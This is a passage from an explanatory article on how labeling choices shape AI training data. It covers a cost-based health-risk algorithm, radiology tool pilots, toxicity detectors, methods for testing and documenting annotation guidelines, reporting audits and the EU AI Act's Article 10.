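| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected. That group accounted for less of the hospital's spending than the group selected by total cost, which matters if the program's purpose is to save money.

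The paper's abstract reports a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which came from a simulation rather than from training on a different label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

Doctors had the final say over many patients, but their review did little to undo the effect of the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9%.

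This case therefore shows each link up to who would get a place in the program. But the selections under the new labels were simulated, and the study did not follow patients to see whether a place would have made them healthier.

The manufacturer's choice to predict cost was defensible, because the program aimed partly to reduce costs, cost data were easy to get, and such predictions were standard across the industry. The implicit decision was to treat the prediction as a measure of need. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

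After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. With the same kind of input data and training process, a trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Radiology tools and what experts do

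A study of five medical AI tools does include annotators, but it shows fewer of the links between labels and harm. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing how managers at a US hospital, mostly practising radiologists, decided whether to adopt the tools. The tools outlined brain tumors, estimated the age of children's bones, looked for breast cancer in mammograms and ultrasound images, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency. Their makers reported high accuracy, including an AUC of 0.989 for bone age and 0.93 for mammograms. All five disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own cases.

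The managers came to suspect the reference labels. Radiologists compare an image with earlier ones and consider the patient's history, and the managers said the tools lacked this know-how. The ultrasound tool, for instance, assessed a growth from two cropped images. Specialists use several medical atlases and methods to assess bone age, so the bone-age tool may have learned a different standard from the one the hospital's doctors used.

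In Lebovitz and colleagues' clearest example, a manager discovered that the radiologists in the mammogram tool's study had not looked at earlier images, which would ordinarily count as malpractice. The developers had wanted a fair comparison, because the tool didn't see earlier images either. Lebovitz and colleagues present this as a flaw in how experts produced the labels, but they also report that the tool's reference labels came from biopsies. If so, withholding the earlier images would mainly have handicapped the radiologists the tool was said to beat, without making the labels wrong.

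The pilots don't show whether the labels caused the poor results. The hospital compared the tools mostly with its own radiologists' opinions, which were uncertain too. A tool might also have failed because the hospital's scanners or patients differed from those in the tool's training data. Nobody retrained a tool on labels that took account of earlier images or patients' histories.

For the chest X-ray tool, the managers changed the labels by deciding to count cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, as "normal" instead of "abnormal". Either label can be reasonable, since a finding can be medically abnormal without being urgent. The change altered how many X-rays moved to the front of the queue, but Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure whether it made any patient wait longer or come to harm.

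The hospital continued with three of the five tools despite the pilots. One manager considered the existing method for brain tumors so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. A tool could therefore be useful even if its labels were doubtful, but such labels made its accuracy hard to judge. This problem persists. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues write in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (2026) that comparisons between AI and experts typically ignore uncertainty in the experts' answers.

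### False alarms from correct labels

Some models wrongly flag people even though the labels may have been right. In August 2017, Perspective gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. Jiang and Vosoughi report that Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, attributed such errors to imbalanced training data. By Jigsaw's account, annotators had mostly labeled the comments correctly, but most comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. Jigsaw responded by giving harmless comments with such words more weight in training, without relabeling anything. Had this removed the false alarms, it would have been good evidence that the labels were not to blame. The scores for these sentences improved, but Jiang and Vosoughi still found similar errors in 2020, so the imbalance may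 have been only part of the cause.

A similar question arises with IBM's detector of "implicit hate", meaning hatred expressed without openly abusive words. IBM deployed it in an internal tool with more than 25,000 users, who found that it often flagged harmless text. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2024) attributes this to an overconfident model trained on only a narrow range of writing styles. Letting the detector abstain when uncertain improved its F1 score by 3% on the remaining cases. But it would also flag harmless text if its annotators had understood "implicit hate" too broadly. To tell these explanations apart, IBM could relabel the same training examples under a narrower definition, train a second detector on them, and compare it with one trained on the original labels plus a wider range of harmless text.

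## Ways to expose and record labeling decisions

Researchers discovered many implicit decisions only by changing one part of a labeling task and comparing the results. A team can make such comparisons before it pays for a full dataset. It can also collect more information with each label, test its guidelines on a language model that hasn't had the annotators' training, and publish its decisions.

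### Piloting two definitions

Trying both options is the most direct way to learn whether a labeling choice matters. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing how models perform on each. They acknowledge the extra cost, but a pilot can keep it small.

Suppose a site is choosing between asking annotators whether a comment would make them leave the discussion and asking whether it attacks a person. It selects 500 user-reported comments, since few ordinary comments are toxic. It randomly assigns annotators to four panels, two for each question. Every comment gets five answers from each panel, and the majority answer becomes that panel's label. That makes 10,000 answers, or about 56 hours of work at 20 seconds each.

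The site needs two panels per question because different people disagree even when they answer the same question. Let $S$ be the number of comments that switch, meaning that both panels for one question label them toxic and both panels for the other don't. Let $D$ be the number on which the two "leave" panels disagree with each other and so do the two "attack" panels. If the question makes no difference, and any panel would label a comment toxic with probability $r$, the comment counts toward $S$ with probability $2r^2(1-r)^2$ and toward $D$ with probability $4r^2(1-r)^2$. Chance alone therefore produces half as many switches as double disagreements, and the site can subtract them:

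$$E = \frac{S - D/2}{500}$$

If 80 comments switch and 20 produce a double disagreement, $E$ is 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 17%. $E$ is roughly the share of comments whose label depends on the question, but it gives little weight to small shifts. For example, a comment whose chance of a "toxic" label moves from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 0.2², or 0.04, of a comment to the expected total. The site should therefore also compare the overall share of toxic labels under each question.

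The site should fix a decision rule before it sees any labels. Suppose it can tolerate up to 5% of labels changing with the question asked. If the whole interval is above 5%, as it is here, the site has to either choose the question that suits its purpose and record why, or collect answers to both. If the whole interval is below 5%, the site can use whichever question is cheaper. If the interval includes 5%, the site labels more comments.

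Someone can read the 80 switched comments in an afternoon. They may be mostly insults to articles, or come mostly from one group of users. Five hundred comments are too few to train a reliable classifier, so a site that finds a large difference could label a few thousand comments under each question, train a model on each set and score both models on both sets of test labels. This is worth doing because different labels don't always produce models with distinct standards, as Kern and colleagues' experiment with screen designs showed.

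A pilot tests only the options that somebody thought of. If every panel sees comments without their threads, the pilot can't measure the effect of hiding the threads. A pilot also doesn't show which question is better, because that requires outside evidence, such as who stops posting.

### Recording which guideline applied

In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri and colleagues propose that annotators record the guidelines that apply to an item and never choose a label at all. The team converts guidelines into labels afterwards with a table of its own. For toxic comments, the table might look like this:

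| Guideline recorded by the annotator | Label for a site that bans personal attacks | Label for a site that wants to keep newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens or insults a person | Toxic | Toxic |
| Sneers at someone's work | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Quotes abuse in order to condemn it | Not toxic | Not toxic |

The annotator supplies a function $h: X \to \mathcal{P}(G)$, which assigns each item in $X$ a set of guidelines from the list $G$. The team supplies a function $r: G \to C$, which assigns each guideline a label from the list $C$. If the team changes its policy, it changes $r$ and keeps the annotators' work. The team still needs a rule for items whose guidelines lead to different labels. Ruggeri and colleagues used a majority vote, which would produce a tie for a comment that quotes one insult to condemn it and adds a new one.

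A test of the method used 200 sentences from news articles, which annotators sorted into subjective and objective using 12 guidelines. One pair of annotators chose labels in the usual way, and another pair recorded guidelines without seeing the labels. The pair that recorded guidelines agreed slightly less on the resulting labels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 and 0.58 on two batches, compared with 0.54 and 0.62 for the other pair. Two people per method are too few to attribute that difference to the method.

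The pair recorded different guidelines for 115 of the 200 sentences, but in 66 of these cases both guidelines led to the same label, which an ordinary dataset would show as agreement. In 25 cases, the pair discussed their disagreement and settled on a guideline that neither had originally chosen. The annotators who chose labels directly said they relied more on their own criteria as the work went on and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences.

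The same check works on models. Ruggeri and colleagues trained one to predict which guideline applied to social media comments about women. It correctly judged whether a comment was sexist for 3,461 of 4,000 comments, but picked the wrong guideline for 423 of those. Such a model may fail when the team changes its policy or when the comments change.

Annotators took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences to record guidelines, compared with 60 to record ordinary labels. A team could record guidelines for a random tenth of its items, which would add only 15% to the total time. It should also offer a "none of these" option to count the cases its guidelines miss.

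Hiding the labels is meant to stop annotators from choosing a label first and then finding a guideline to justify it. This can only partly work, because anyone who reads "threatens or insults a person" can guess the label. The record also doesn't show how annotators understood a guideline. Two people can both choose "sneers at someone's work" and mean different things by "sneers".

### Giving the guidelines to a model

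People who have worked on a project for months may no longer notice what its guidelines leave out. A language model that labels from the guidelines has only their text and its general knowledge, so its mistakes can point to unwritten rules that annotators learned in training.

*Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a collection of medical abstracts in which experts had marked every disease name and put it in one of four categories. GPT-4o did the same task with different instructions. The team compared its work on a few sample abstracts with the experts' labels, then had either the model or a human expert revise the guidelines to address the errors. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's marks that were right with the share of the experts' marks it found (1 is perfect).

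| Instructions | Right words and right category | Right words, any category |
|---|---|---|
| Short task description | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Original guidelines | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Guidelines revised by the model | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Guidelines revised by a human expert | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Some errors came from conventions that a newcomer would be unlikely to guess. The experts' labels followed MeSH, a medical vocabulary that lists "tumor" as a synonym for a disease term, but GPT-4o often left the word unmarked. Myotonic dystrophy appeared as "DM", because MeSH already used "MD" for muscular dystrophy. The human expert's revision of the guidelines helped mainly with categories, but for one category, phrases that name several diseases at once, the F1 score fell from 0.42 with the original guidelines to 0.07.

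Newer models benefit less from revised guidelines. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) repeated the exercise with three families of models and three collections of abstracts. On the same disease collection, GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a short description, 0.73 with the original guidelines and 0.76 after a model had revised them. Across the study, revision typically added only 0.01 to 0.03, and only Gemini's gains were statistically significant on every collection. One new rule required GPT-5 to mark each condition in a list of symptoms. In the ten abstracts used for revision, this rule reduced missed mentions of one kind from seven to one, but the revised guidelines also caused new false positives.

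So models can follow much of a guideline written for people, and part of GPT-4o's trouble in 2025 probably came from the model's weakness rather than a gap in the guidelines. A team can tell these causes apart by giving the same guidelines to a person with no training on the project. If the person and the model make the same mistake, the guidelines are the more likely cause.

Disagreement between models can also show where a guideline is unclear. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with transcripts of tutoring sessions, for which two experts had spent six months refining a codebook, the equivalent of annotation guidelines. The team went back to the earliest version and had six models use it to label 6,595 utterances. They measured disagreement about each utterance as

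$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 6}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$. This is 0 when all six models agree, about 0.39 when they split evenly between two labels, and 1 when each chooses a different label. Experts then labeled selected high-disagreement utterances and explained their reasoning, and a language model used the explanations to revise the codebook. With the result, models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the codebook that took six months.

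The experts evidently knew things that a model could not learn from their codebook. The comparison makes the quicker method look better than it is, though, because the experts who explained their reasoning were already familiar with the task. Their input was essential. Two automatic methods that revised the codebook without correct labels did worse than the unrevised codebook.

This approach can't find a gap that every model fills in the same way. If the guidelines don't mention quoted slurs and all six models label them toxic, $D$ is 0 and nobody looks at them. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that when a concept is vague, models may base their labels on surface features such as fluency or promotional language instead. In their demonstrations, choices such as prompt wording or model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage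 points. People should also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree. Another quick test is to delete one guideline and rerun the model. If no labels change, the model may have been relying on its defaults on that point even with the guideline in place.

### How much guidelines should settle

One objection to work on guidelines is that they can never be complete. Making them longer doesn't solve the problem, because Razeghi's argument that principles don't apply themselves applies to guidelines of any length. Long guidelines also take time to read. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) reports that one set of rules for marking names of people, places and other entities in English runs to 72 single-spaced pages.

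A team can log how it resolves cases that its guidelines leave open. For example, when a reviewer decides how to label comments that quote slurs, the team can record the date, the comment that raised the question, the options considered, who decided, and which earlier labels need another look. Each entry takes only a few minutes. The log also helps the team decide when to stop adding rules. If the last ten rules changed almost no labels, an eleventh is probably not worth the annotators' time.

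Detailed rules may raise agreement by suppressing good judgment. The rule "Any comment with a slur is toxic" is easy to apply consistently, but it mislabels comments from people who describe abuse they have received. Annotators who notice this can't report it if they can only apply the rule. Asking them to record both what the guidelines imply and whether they agree would take one more click and preserve their judgment. A rule that annotators apply consistently but often object to probably needs rewriting.

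### Datasheets and what papers leave out

Researchers who reuse a dataset depend on what its makers wrote down. The best-known template, *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru and colleagues (2021), is a list of questions about why the makers created the dataset, how they collected and labeled the data, whether they kept the raw version, and which uses they advise against. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues (2022), covers annotation in more detail, including which parts of a task are subjective, how the team chose the wording of its instructions, whom it recruited and why, and how individual answers relate to the published labels. Högberg and colleagues would also have dataset makers record how other choices could have changed the results, and what conditions a new setting must meet for the labels to suit it.

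Audits show that published papers usually omit much of this information. Geiger and colleagues examined papers that trained classifiers on Twitter data, 74 of which had created their own labels. Of these, 24% gave no information about who did the labeling, 47% gave none about instructions, and 85% gave none about training. None of the 11 papers that used crowdworkers mentioned pay. A follow-up led by Geiger, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), found similar gaps across other disciplines. Of 45 papers with original labels, 42% gave no information about the labelers and 49% gave none about instructions.

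Reporting has since improved, at least in research on language. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers at major conferences and in a journal.

| Reported for the task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the task | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training of annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
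| Whether annotators were paid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Number of annotators per item | 68.9% | 63.2% |

Even in the later period, most papers didn't release usable guidelines. For 90.4% of tasks overall, papers reported how annotators were recruited, but they usually didn't give the exact instructions. Reporting was also worse when people judged a model's outputs than when they built a dataset.

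In 2022 these conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump in reporting when it was introduced. Reporting had been improving since 2018 and then improved more slowly. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, and the study can't show what would have happened without it.

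These percentages are approximate. The search favored papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts, and those papers may report it better than most. Judging whether a paper reports a detail is also partly subjective. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' human readers agreed on 79.2% of the details they extracted, and guideline availability was among the harder details. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an audit of 284 papers on human evaluation of long AI-written texts, the readers reached 73% agreement after several rounds of feedback. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes more structured records of whether people or models did the labeling, with ratings of the instructions, rubrics and examples they received.

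Even with a better template, researchers can't record a decision that nobody noticed, such as hiding the rest of a thread from annotators. Publishing screenshots of the annotation instrument would let readers spot such decisions.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will soon regulate the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers must have suitable practices for design choices and data preparation, which explicitly includes annotation, labeling and aggregation. They must also formulate their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is close to a legal duty to name the construct. For example, a company that trains a hiring tool on managers' ratings would have to state its assumption that the ratings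 measure ability and not, say, how much a manager likes someone.

Article 10 also requires data to be as free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. Whether a label is wrong depends on how the label is defined, so a provider must define its labels before it can show that it meets this requirement. The Act separately requires technical documentation to describe labeling procedures.

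These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the leasing association Leaseurope.

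Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary comment filter isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A provider that is covered must formulate its assumptions, but Article 10 doesn't require any particular test of them, such as a pilot with a second definition. The provider must give regulators the technical documentation on request, but the public has no general right to see it.

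### Does disclosure change anything?

Skeptics can point out that disclosure often has little effect. Most researchers still use ImageNet's original labels, for example, despite their documented flaws. A developer on a deadline may not read a datasheet.

Disclosure has helped most when it let outsiders examine the labeling themselves. Tsipras and colleagues could repeat ImageNet's labeling task because they knew what its annotators had seen. A statement that "trained annotators followed detailed guidelines" would not have let them do this. Teams could help far more by releasing their guidelines, with the dates of any changes, and each annotator's separate answers, though privacy sometimes limits what they can release. In both audits Geiger led, only 11% of the papers with original labels linked to their data.
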